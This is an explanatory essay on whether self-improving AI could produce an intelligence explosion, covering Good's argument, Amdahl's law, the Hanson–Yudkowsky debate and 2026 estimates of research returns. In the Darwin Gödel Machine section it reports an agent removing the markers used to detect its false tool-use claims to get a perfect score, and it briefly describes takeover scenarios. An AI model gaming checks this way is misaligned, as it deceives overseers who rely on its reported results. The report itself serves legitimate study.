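Self-improvement can also approach a limit without ever stopping. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better successor, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, never exceeds 20. In general, if the first gain is a and each later gain is r times the one before, with r below 1, the total approaches a/(1 − r).

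The table starts with a machine at level 100, which stands for human ability, and a first gain of 10. In the last row the second gain is 10/2, the third 10/3, and so on.

| Later gains | After 10 improvements | After 1,000 improvements | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half the last | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Each 10% smaller than the last | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| Each 1% smaller than the last | 196 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
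| 10 divided by the number of the improvement | 129 | 175 | none |

The process in the last row has no limit but needs 12,367 improvements to reach 200, while the one in the third row passes 200 after eleven. Whether a limit exists therefore matters less than how high it is and how quickly the gains shrink, and Good's four steps don't establish either of these.

Yampolskiy's example of self-improvement that stops is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds, though these figures are only illustrative. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* is more optimistic. It accepts that returns shrink at each level of a system, from hardware to learning methods, but counts around 30 sublevels whose gains might multiply. If each contributed only 10%, the whole system would become about 17 times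 better, assuming that an improvement at one level does not use up the room for improvement at another.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

When Yampolskiy wrote his survey in 2015, he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The best-known design was the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are very hard to find. Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine cannot fully certify a successor that reasons by the same rules.

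Later systems use tests instead of proofs. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, from 2023, starts with a short program that prompts a language model for several improved versions of another program and keeps the one with the best score. The researchers then ran this improver on its own code. The new version produced better programs than the original on a small set of tasks, though the language model itself did not change.

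In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and her colleagues applied the idea to a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. The agent examined records of its failures, proposed a change to its own software and produced a modified copy. The researchers tested each copy on programming problems and kept an archive of working versions, including weaker ones that might lead to better ones later. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14% to 31% on another test. Part of the gain came from better editing tools and from comparing several solutions.

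Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and scores the results automatically. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that it found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work requires. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Gemini models do some of AlphaEvolve's work, so this is a real feedback loop, but DeepMind put the saving in Gemini's total training time at only 1%.

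None of these systems meets Mahoney's conditions. People chose the tests, and the programs could not replace them with tests of their own. The language models had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is outside information. The method is close to the evolution that Mahoney excluded, except that a model suggests reasoned changes instead of random ones.

But they refute his claim that an agent must already be as smart as the agents it can make or test. DeepMind's researchers could check the method with 48 multiplications even though they couldn't find it themselves. The first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved a fifth of the problems, and its descendants solved half. An external test doesn't prevent an agent from surpassing the people who wrote the test, as long as they can recognize a correct answer.

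Tests raise two of Mahoney's other worries again. An agent that solves every problem in a set can gain nothing more from it, just as in solved chess, so somebody must supply harder problems. Agents may also cheat. In one of Zhang's experiments, an agent that was supposed to stop making false claims about using its tools removed the markers researchers used to detect those claims, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Schmid writes that even an unchanging model can keep improving its surroundings if it has an "honest verifier", but for many kinds of work nobody knows how to build one.

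Whether this is already recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026) finds that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models, while others require the feedback to be strong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, files a post about AI spending per researcher under the same label. Turing Post observes that most current systems improve their workflows or adjust a model after its main training, but do not design new foundation models. By the loosest definition, the process had begun by 2026, but no one has shown that any of these systems can continue it without people to set new tests, supply computing power and decide what counts as better.

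## Whether faster thinking alone can speed up discovery

The self-improving systems of the 2020s worked on code, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Most questions about the world take much longer to test. Kevin Kelly based an objection to the singularity on this delay in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium on 29 September 2008. He blamed "thinkism", the belief that clever thinking is enough to solve a problem, on "a confusion between intelligence and work".

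Kelly asked readers to imagine that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and answered that "not much" would happen the next day. He was attacking a scenario from a Singularity Institute essay, in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better devices.

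According to Kelly, thinking needs data, and nobody has enough data on why cells age. Getting it requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. Simulations don't avoid the delay, because researchers still have to compare them with real cells. Kelly made the same argument about physics, where finding new particles requires a collider. For example, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not find it until 2012, with a machine that took more than a decade to build.

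Kelly went too far when he added that physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" without a collider. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, so he learned something new from data more than fifty years old. But his theory also predicted how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers could not confirm that until the eclipse of 1919.

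Kelly granted that machines would probably surpass people, quite possibly long before 2045, and that they would speed up science. He denied only that the results would be instant. That argument does not support his opening claim that nobody needs to worry about the singularity in their lifetime, because if science ran ten times faster, a century's worth of discoveries would arrive in ten years.

### Designers who keep doubling their speed

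Sotala's list of answers shows why defenders expected such speed. It repeats Yudkowsky's 1996 example of designers who run on the computers they improve, so that each generation takes half as long as the one before. If T is the total time in years, then

T = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So T/2 = T − 2, and T = 4 years.

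The scenario assumes that each generation needs two years of the designers' own time and nothing else. Suppose that 10% of the original two years, or 2.4 months, is spent waiting for factories and tests, and that this wait never gets shorter. The first generation still takes two years, but no later one can take less than 2.4 months. The table gives the time for ten generations, after which the computers are 1,024 times as fast.

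| Share of the work that never speeds up | Time for ten generations | Time per generation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | shrinks toward zero |
| 10% | 5.6 years | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 12.0 years | 1 year |
| All | 20 years | 2 years |

With any fixed delay, however short, the series no longer ends on a particular date. Speed still grows 32-fold every year with a delay of 2.4 months, so Kelly's objection rules out an instant singularity but not a very fast one. The delay would be longer with the methods of the 2020s, since a silicon wafer spends about three months in a modern chip factory and a new factory takes years to build.

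### Amdahl's law

The general rule comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who argued in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. It is the same limit that stops a program from using extra processor cores well. If f is the share of the time that stays fixed, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

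S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

For a research project in which 10% of the time is waiting, thinking a thousand times faster gives 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9.

| Fixed share | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, further gains depend mostly on the fixed share. Kelly in effect claimed that this share is large for the problems people care about most. His opponents could reply that it is small, or that a more intelligent researcher would find ways to reduce it. If better methods cut the waiting in the 10% example to a fifth, the overall speedup would rise from 9.9 times to 48 times.

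The COVID-19 vaccines support both sides. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a design. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%. (The two days also relied on years of earlier work on related viruses.)

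But the other eleven months were also short by earlier standards. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages of testing, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Money, urgency and a large number of infections shortened the wait far more than faster thinking could have.

### How much a fast mind could learn from little data

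Yudkowsky had published his answer four months before Kelly's essay. His short story *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, then resumes ten years later with another such message. Scientists spend the years between working out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. From the second picture they infer laws of motion, which they correct after the third. By the fifth, they can predict the picture almost exactly.

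The senders are slow, stupid aliens who run humanity's world as a simulation. By the time they have finished teaching humanity their word for "rock", people understand them well enough to take over. Yudkowsky meant the humans to stand for a superhuman AI and the aliens to stand for humanity. He concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame.

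One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so a million bits could in principle pick out one possibility from 2^1,000,000. Human scientists don't come anywhere near this limit. But reaching it would take infinite computing power, because the ideal method compares every hypothesis that a computer could express.

The falling apple shows a limit to what thinking alone can discover. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for its fall differ by less than one part in a billion, which is too little for any webcam to record. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a bit with no correlation to a quantity conveys no information about it. He claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. The machine would need other evidence, such as observations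 of Mercury's orbit or an eclipse, to choose between the two theories.

The humans in the story also think extremely fast. Half a billion years pass for them in three of the aliens' days, which makes them about sixty billion times faster. Even so, they study the results of alien experiments, and they need alien laboratories and someone to mix the contents of some vials before they can build anything. They need very few experiments of their own because the aliens have already done so many. The story has the same plot as the scenario Kelly attacked, including the proteins that arrive by post.

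*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, gives historical examples of ideas that came late although people had everything they needed. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, but nobody made devices of similar complexity for more than 1,400 years. These cases show that a lack of ideas can delay an invention for centuries, but not how common this is, because the list leaves out inventions that had to wait for new measurements or materials.

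*Think Twice* also cites an experiment in which half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They had seen Napoleon before, and if a person knows 5,000 faces, picking one takes only about 12 bits. The experiment is evidence that a mind with a lot of knowledge needs little new data, but the participants had acquired that knowledge through years of looking at faces and pictures.

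### Better experiments and more of them

*Think Twice* suggests that even if experiments are necessary, they could be done faster, more efficiently or in parallel, starting with the most useful ones. On this view, a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

That ratio is sometimes realistic. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A technician who tests them one by one may need 999 tests. The technician could instead mix drops from half of the samples, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the bad sample, which takes only ten tests. This saves material, but the ten tests have to be done one after another. A robot could run all 999 separate tests at once and finish in a tenth of the time.

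Neither method shortens a single slow experiment. *Think Twice* proposes that doctors could defeat ageing by repairing damage to the body faster than it builds up, without understanding everything about the cell. A machine might find such a treatment quickly, but doctors would still have to wait to learn whether treated people live thirty years longer, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

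The same reply cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years. It estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than before the war, though it describes this figure as subjective. Some of the work predates those six years, since British engineers had demonstrated radar in 1935 and a German jet flew days before the war began. Faster thinking was also not the main cause of the speedup. More than 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, went on factories and on producing the material for the bombs.

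Protein folding is a better test, because it is the first problem the AI solves in the scenario Kelly mocked. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in half a century, often spending months or years on one.

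AlphaFold could make these predictions only because its makers had trained it on about 170,000 of those experimental structures. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, but once there was enough, a computer could predict millions of other structures without a new experiment for each. Working out a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a medicine, because researchers still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein and test it on animals and people.

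### Experience that machines can share

Jeff Hawkins made a related objection in IEEE Spectrum's special report, saying that a rapid, exponential increase in machine intelligence "will never happen" because intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training" and not only by brain size or algorithms. A longer version of his statement, in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, adds that people will have to train machines in particular fields, and that this takes time. On this view, a better brain designed by a machine would learn better but still need training.

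One reply is that intelligence, if it means the power to steer events towards a goal, doesn't necessarily require outside experience. This is true of chess, where the rules contain everything a player needs to know, but not of medicine or politics, where nobody can steer events reliably without knowing how the world responds. The other, better reply is that a machine on the internet could run billions of copies, each learning something different, and pass every lesson on to all of them almost at once.

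Sotala had made the same point about copying memories in 2007, and even Hawkins accepted part of it. *The Future of Intelligence*, course notes on a chapter of his earlier book, lists speed and the ability to make copies among the reasons intelligent machines could be disruptive in the long term.

AI companies now train their models in roughly this way. Thousands of chips hold copies of the same network, and each processes different text. Each chip calculates how its text would change the network's weights, then the chips average their results and continue from the same improved network. A large model can take in more text in a few months than a person could read in thousands of years, and a company can then copy the model to another computer in minutes. Hawkins was right that intelligent machines would need a great deal of training, but he wrongly assumed that it had to take them nearly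 as long as it takes people.

Parallel learning has limits as well. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a network needs fewer training steps if each step covers more examples, but only up to a point. After that, extra chips hardly shorten the training, because each step has to start from the result of the last. Machines can also share only what at least one of them has learned, so even a billion copies that had read every medical journal would have no data on the effects of a drug that nobody has tested.

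### Loosemore and Goertzel's answer to Sandberg

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He listed seven possible factors, including investment, software complexity, available hardware and the need to gather data through experiments. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that none of them would stop a human-level machine from becoming a hundred or a thousand times as capable.

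They took seriously the objection that some experiments are slow, and noted that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they thought an intelligent experimenter might avoid some delays that look unavoidable. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a machine might get the same information from tiny, quick experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that if research is short of scientists, it would be a remarkable coincidence if experiments had reached their maximum speed at the same moment. They noted that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, and don't complain that nature is too slow. They concluded that any limit on the speed of experiments must lie further off.

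However, a shortage of scientists doesn't mean that experiments are unimportant. Suppose a project takes six months of planning and analysis and six months of waiting for results. Doubling the number of scientists might cut the planning and analysis to three months, so the company has good reason to want them, but waiting already takes up half the time. The company's complaints don't show how long each part takes, because it can hire more scientists but can't make cells divide faster. The argument does make it likely that more researchers would find some faster methods, but it gives no reason to expect methods a thousand times faster.

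Loosemore and Goertzel also wrote that a machine a thousand times as capable as a person might produce the next thousand years of science in one year. They added in brackets that this assumes experiments don't become a significant limit, an assumption Kelly disputed. Elsewhere they counted even a century-long rise to that level as an explosion. Kelly could accept an explosion that slow without giving up his argument about experiments.

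### What faster coding did for software by 2026

By 2026 AI had made coding, one kind of intellectual work, much faster, so researchers could measure what happened to the rest of the software development process. Among 802 developers whom He and colleagues (2026) followed, the output of code changes roughly doubled. That figure counts a one-line correction the same as a month's work, and it does not measure whether users got more or better software.

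MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what this means. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases only 1.3 times more frequent, then

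1.3 = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/2.8)

and f is about 0.64. On this reading, nearly two thirds of the work of producing a release did not get faster, and even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%. The estimate is crude, because 180% is the highest figure in the study, and more activity is not the same as greater speed. Developers may also have used AI for small improvements that they would otherwise have skipped.

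These results support Kelly's general point that speeding up one part of a job can do little to speed up the whole, but they are weaker evidence for his claim about nature. People do much of the remaining work in software, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and approving releases. A system that was better than people at those tasks too could speed them up, though it could not give users more hours to try new programs. The share of the work that AI could not take over in 2026 may therefore be much larger than the share that no intelligence could speed up.

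### Computing power as the laboratory of AI research

An intelligence explosion depends most directly on research into AI itself. Nobody can reliably tell by thought alone whether a new training method will work, so this research needs experiments, though not on living cells. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, and only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training of the models OpenAI released.

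A thousand times as many ideas would be of limited use if a company could test only as many as before. AIs doing the research would also run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so the thinking and the testing would compete for hardware. But better researchers might waste fewer experiments or learn the same things from smaller models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, a company could make up for a shortage of computing power with more research work. Their second model took into account that experiments at the scale of the leading AI systems need more computing power as those systems grow. In that model, extra research work achieved little without extra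 computing power. They could not determine from their data which of the two models is right.

A longer record of the same companies couldn't settle the question for superhuman systems either. People did the research in those years, and the number of researchers and their computing budgets changed gradually. A company that suddenly had a thousand times as much research work per chip would be far outside the data. The estimates also can't show whether a superhuman researcher would find a way to learn from a cheap experiment what people had learned only from expensive ones.

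## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even if experiments were no obstacle, a self-improving machine might slow down, because researchers usually make the easy improvements first. Each new version would be a better researcher than the last, but it would also face harder problems. Good's intelligence explosion happens only if ability grows faster than difficulty, and he gave no reason to expect that. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in their blog debate of late 2008, and much of the debate was about what evidence could settle the question.

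### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson accepted that growth might become extremely fast. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, he divided human history into three eras. The economy grew at a fairly steady rate within each era, and the rate rose quite suddenly to a much higher level when the next era began.

| Era | Doubling time | Faster than the era before by |
|---|---|---|
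| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

The figure for hunters describes population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years. Hanson wrote that if another such jump came, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures imply a slower pace, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months and divided by 250 is three weeks.

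Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, and Hanson admitted that nobody understands the Industrial Revolution well. He wrote on his blog that the published article began "a bit too boldly", and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

He thought the most likely cause was a copy of a human brain, made by scanning a real brain and simulating every cell in it. The first copy might cost millions of dollars, but the millionth might cost only thousands. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could do most people's work would affect the whole economy. Factories could also produce trained workers far faster than parents and schools can. This forecast only requires machines as capable as people, so it does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

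Hanson expected improvement within an era to be gradual. A tractor has thousands of parts, so a large improvement to one part makes the whole tractor only slightly better. He also argued that most improvements come from people who build and use things, and few from research laboratories. The world economy has more parts and more users than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly. World output from 1950 to 2003 fits this view, since no single technology visibly changed its growth. Hanson therefore thought it unlikely that one machine would soon make a rapid series of inventions and take over the world within a week.

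### Engelbart's tools

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary company that improves its own tools, and Hanson's next post discussed a real case. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considered this close to ideal conditions for a small group to race ahead of everyone else. Yet the tools did not make Engelbart's team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

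Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed any great idea. He doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among many makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be able to take over the world if a small team with better tools could not.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a recent programming contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives this explanation some support. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements together made the training 33 times faster, so the average improvement raised the speed by only about 4%. A few may have been much larger, but no single idea produced most of the gain.

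Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He said it lacked "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse saves an inventor some time but doesn't improve the brain, which still does most of the inventing. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term. He saw no reason why early successes should help AIs achieve later ones more than they help human teams.

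### Brains of a fixed design

Yudkowsky's wider reply also applied to Hanson's growth eras. Farmers, scientists and engineers have all worked with brains of the same basic design. They passed on knowledge and found better ways to acquire it, but none could use what they learned to redesign how their brains store memories or solve problems. An AI that found a better way to store memories could install it and then use the improved memory to search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky concluded that we cannot predict growth under these conditions from the economic record, because the record contains no such feedback loop.

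Yudkowsky also argued from evolution, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) later gave a short version of the argument. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Large gains in ability therefore did not require enormously more effort each time, even though natural selection itself never got better at design, so a designer that improved along with its designs should do better.

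Yudkowsky called this version "incredibly oversimplified". There is no scale for comparing the gain from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the gain that followed. The argument also rests only on the line that led to humans, the only animals able to ask the question. Lines in which brains stopped growing would suggest a different conclusion. And even if each step was about as hard for evolution as the last, the same may not be true for engineers working on computer programs.

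Hanson answered that almost anything can seem unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features one picks. Earlier growth had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was how similar those cases were to an AI that changes its own design. He preferred patterns that economists had tested on many cases to a new, untested theory.

The demand was fair, because Yudkowsky had given a good reason to distrust the old growth rates but no new rate follows from it. Hanson, however, estimated the size of the next jump from his pattern of past growth eras, which had hardly been tested either. Neither man had an agreed way to calculate how a machine's extra ability compares with the extra difficulty of its task.

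### Ability against difficulty

A simple model makes this comparison. Suppose that every doubling of a machine's ability doubles the speed of its research, and that each doubling takes *d* times as much work as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of d/2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, doubling number *n* takes

T = 12 × (d/2)^(n − 1) months

The table gives results for several values of *d*. Ten doublings make the machine 1,024 times as able as it was at the start.

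| d | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75 | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 | 12, 11.4, 10.8 | 8.0 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2.1 | 12, 12.6, 13.2 | 12.6 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27 | 113 years |

Every improvement in the table helps with the next one, as Good's argument requires. In the last row, each improvement helps too little, and progress becomes very slow. In the first row, the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.75), or 48 months, however many doublings there are.

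Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that a self-improving process should either stall or explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In the model that rate is *d* = 2, and he is correct if the doublings continue without limit. Over ten doublings, however, growth looks much like steady growth even when *d* is slightly above or below 2, so a gradual rise to a thousand times the starting level requires less of a coincidence than he supposed.

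The model also assumes that doubling the machine's ability doubles its research speed. If doubling ability makes research only *s* times faster, each doubling takes *d/s* times as long as the one before. Predicting an explosion therefore requires knowing both *d* and *s*, and either could change as the machine improves.

### Fishing in a pond that empties

Thorstad argues that *d* is bound to rise. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are clever and live deep down. The difficulty lies in the pond, so it remains even if a machine does the fishing instead of a person. His examples include drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries also increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971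 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

These figures show that progress takes increasing effort, so *d* is above 1, but an explosion fails only if *d* is above *s*. The cost of new drugs can't be converted into a value of *d*, because it measures effort per drug rather than per doubling. The figures for computer chips can be converted. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. If each doubling had also made the researchers 20% faster, chip development would have accelerated without more staff.

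Economists who model AI research make the same point more formally. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out their usual equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the state of the technology, L the amount of research labour and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of people, growth slows whenever β is above zero, as Thorstad says. But if AIs do the research and A is the efficiency of their software, doubling A doubles the number of AIs that the same chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. The total exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. This is the same condition as *d* below 2. Ord adds that the result describes an explosion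 in the number of workers, because the AIs in this model need less computing power but don't become more intelligent.

Thorstad's evidence on computing power bears on *s*. In every field that Thompson and colleagues examined, exponentially more computing had produced steady gains at best. Ord objects that this depends on the scale, since steady gains in a chess program's Elo rating are exponential gains in its odds of winning. He is right that neither scale is the natural one. But the defenders need to know how much faster a program would make research, and no chess score measures that.

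Thorstad shows that two well-known arguments for an explosion are weak. Chalmers argued in effect for a high *s*, because he thought that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was a comparison between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 for a low *d*. He assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with a roughly constant amount of research, which would mean that no doubling took more work than the last. The eighteenfold increase in research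 effort contradicts that assumption.

Thorstad also insists that fast growth would have to last. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad demands strong evidence because he is disputing the strong claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people. He accepts that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration, and Hanson's forecast is one of these.

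### How long each round takes

How fast an explosion grows depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number rose this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If none had been late, the same factor would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

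Ord calls the length of a round of improvement the generation time and thinks most models of AI progress neglect it. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. If a round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each might add far more than the last, but the total after four rounds is still finite.

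Infinite ability by a fixed date would need infinitely many rounds before that date, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Making each round half as long as the last is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had used such a series in 1985. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so ability would not become infinite by any date. In the model above with *d* = 1.5, the twentieth doubling would have to take a day and a half.

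Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. He considers this sort of growth much more likely than a true mathematical singularity. In one scenario he finds plausible, progress continues at its human pace until AIs take over more of the research. It then accelerates as the rounds of improvement get shorter, settles into a faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. This looks more like Hanson's switch between eras than Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, although it leaves open whether one company would get far ahead.

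Ord does not find the slower version reassuring, because even if AIs made research only ten times faster, companies and governments would have to deal with a decade of progress every year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

### Estimates of the returns in 2026

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to measure the loop. The most complete attempt is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if a company hired nobody and bought no chips. Research makes training more efficient, so the same chips produce a more capable model, and the more capable model then adds to the research. Progress accelerates on its own if

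return to research × capability gained from efficiency × research gained from capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. In the simple model, *d* is then 2.

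One analysis measures capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. It estimates that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Based on what AI companies report about their engineers, the analysis estimates the actual gain at around 9% and concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

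At 9% a point, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times faster, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 16 and 21 months. Actual progress has not slowed like this, because companies have kept adding people and chips.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown, and the published estimates differ. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

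| Yearly growth in efficiency | d | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 18% |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 13% |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% is enough. The two lower estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, while the two higher ones cover the whole process. Research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort did grow faster, the return to research would be lower and the gain needed per point would be higher.

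The 9% figure is no more certain. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find these self-reports hard to interpret, but they think the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR, two of these researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

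An acceleration might also be brief. AI helps most with tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making existing code run faster. But if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. When a new robot arrives, the harvest jumps as the robot picks the fruit within its reach. The jump is not evidence of lasting growth, because the next one requires a taller robot.

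In a test using the NanoGPT speedrun, METR had six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. People had already found the easiest improvements by then. Those improvements had taken roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. It is also an average, so it does not show whether the later improvements were harder than the early ones, which an estimate of *d* requires.

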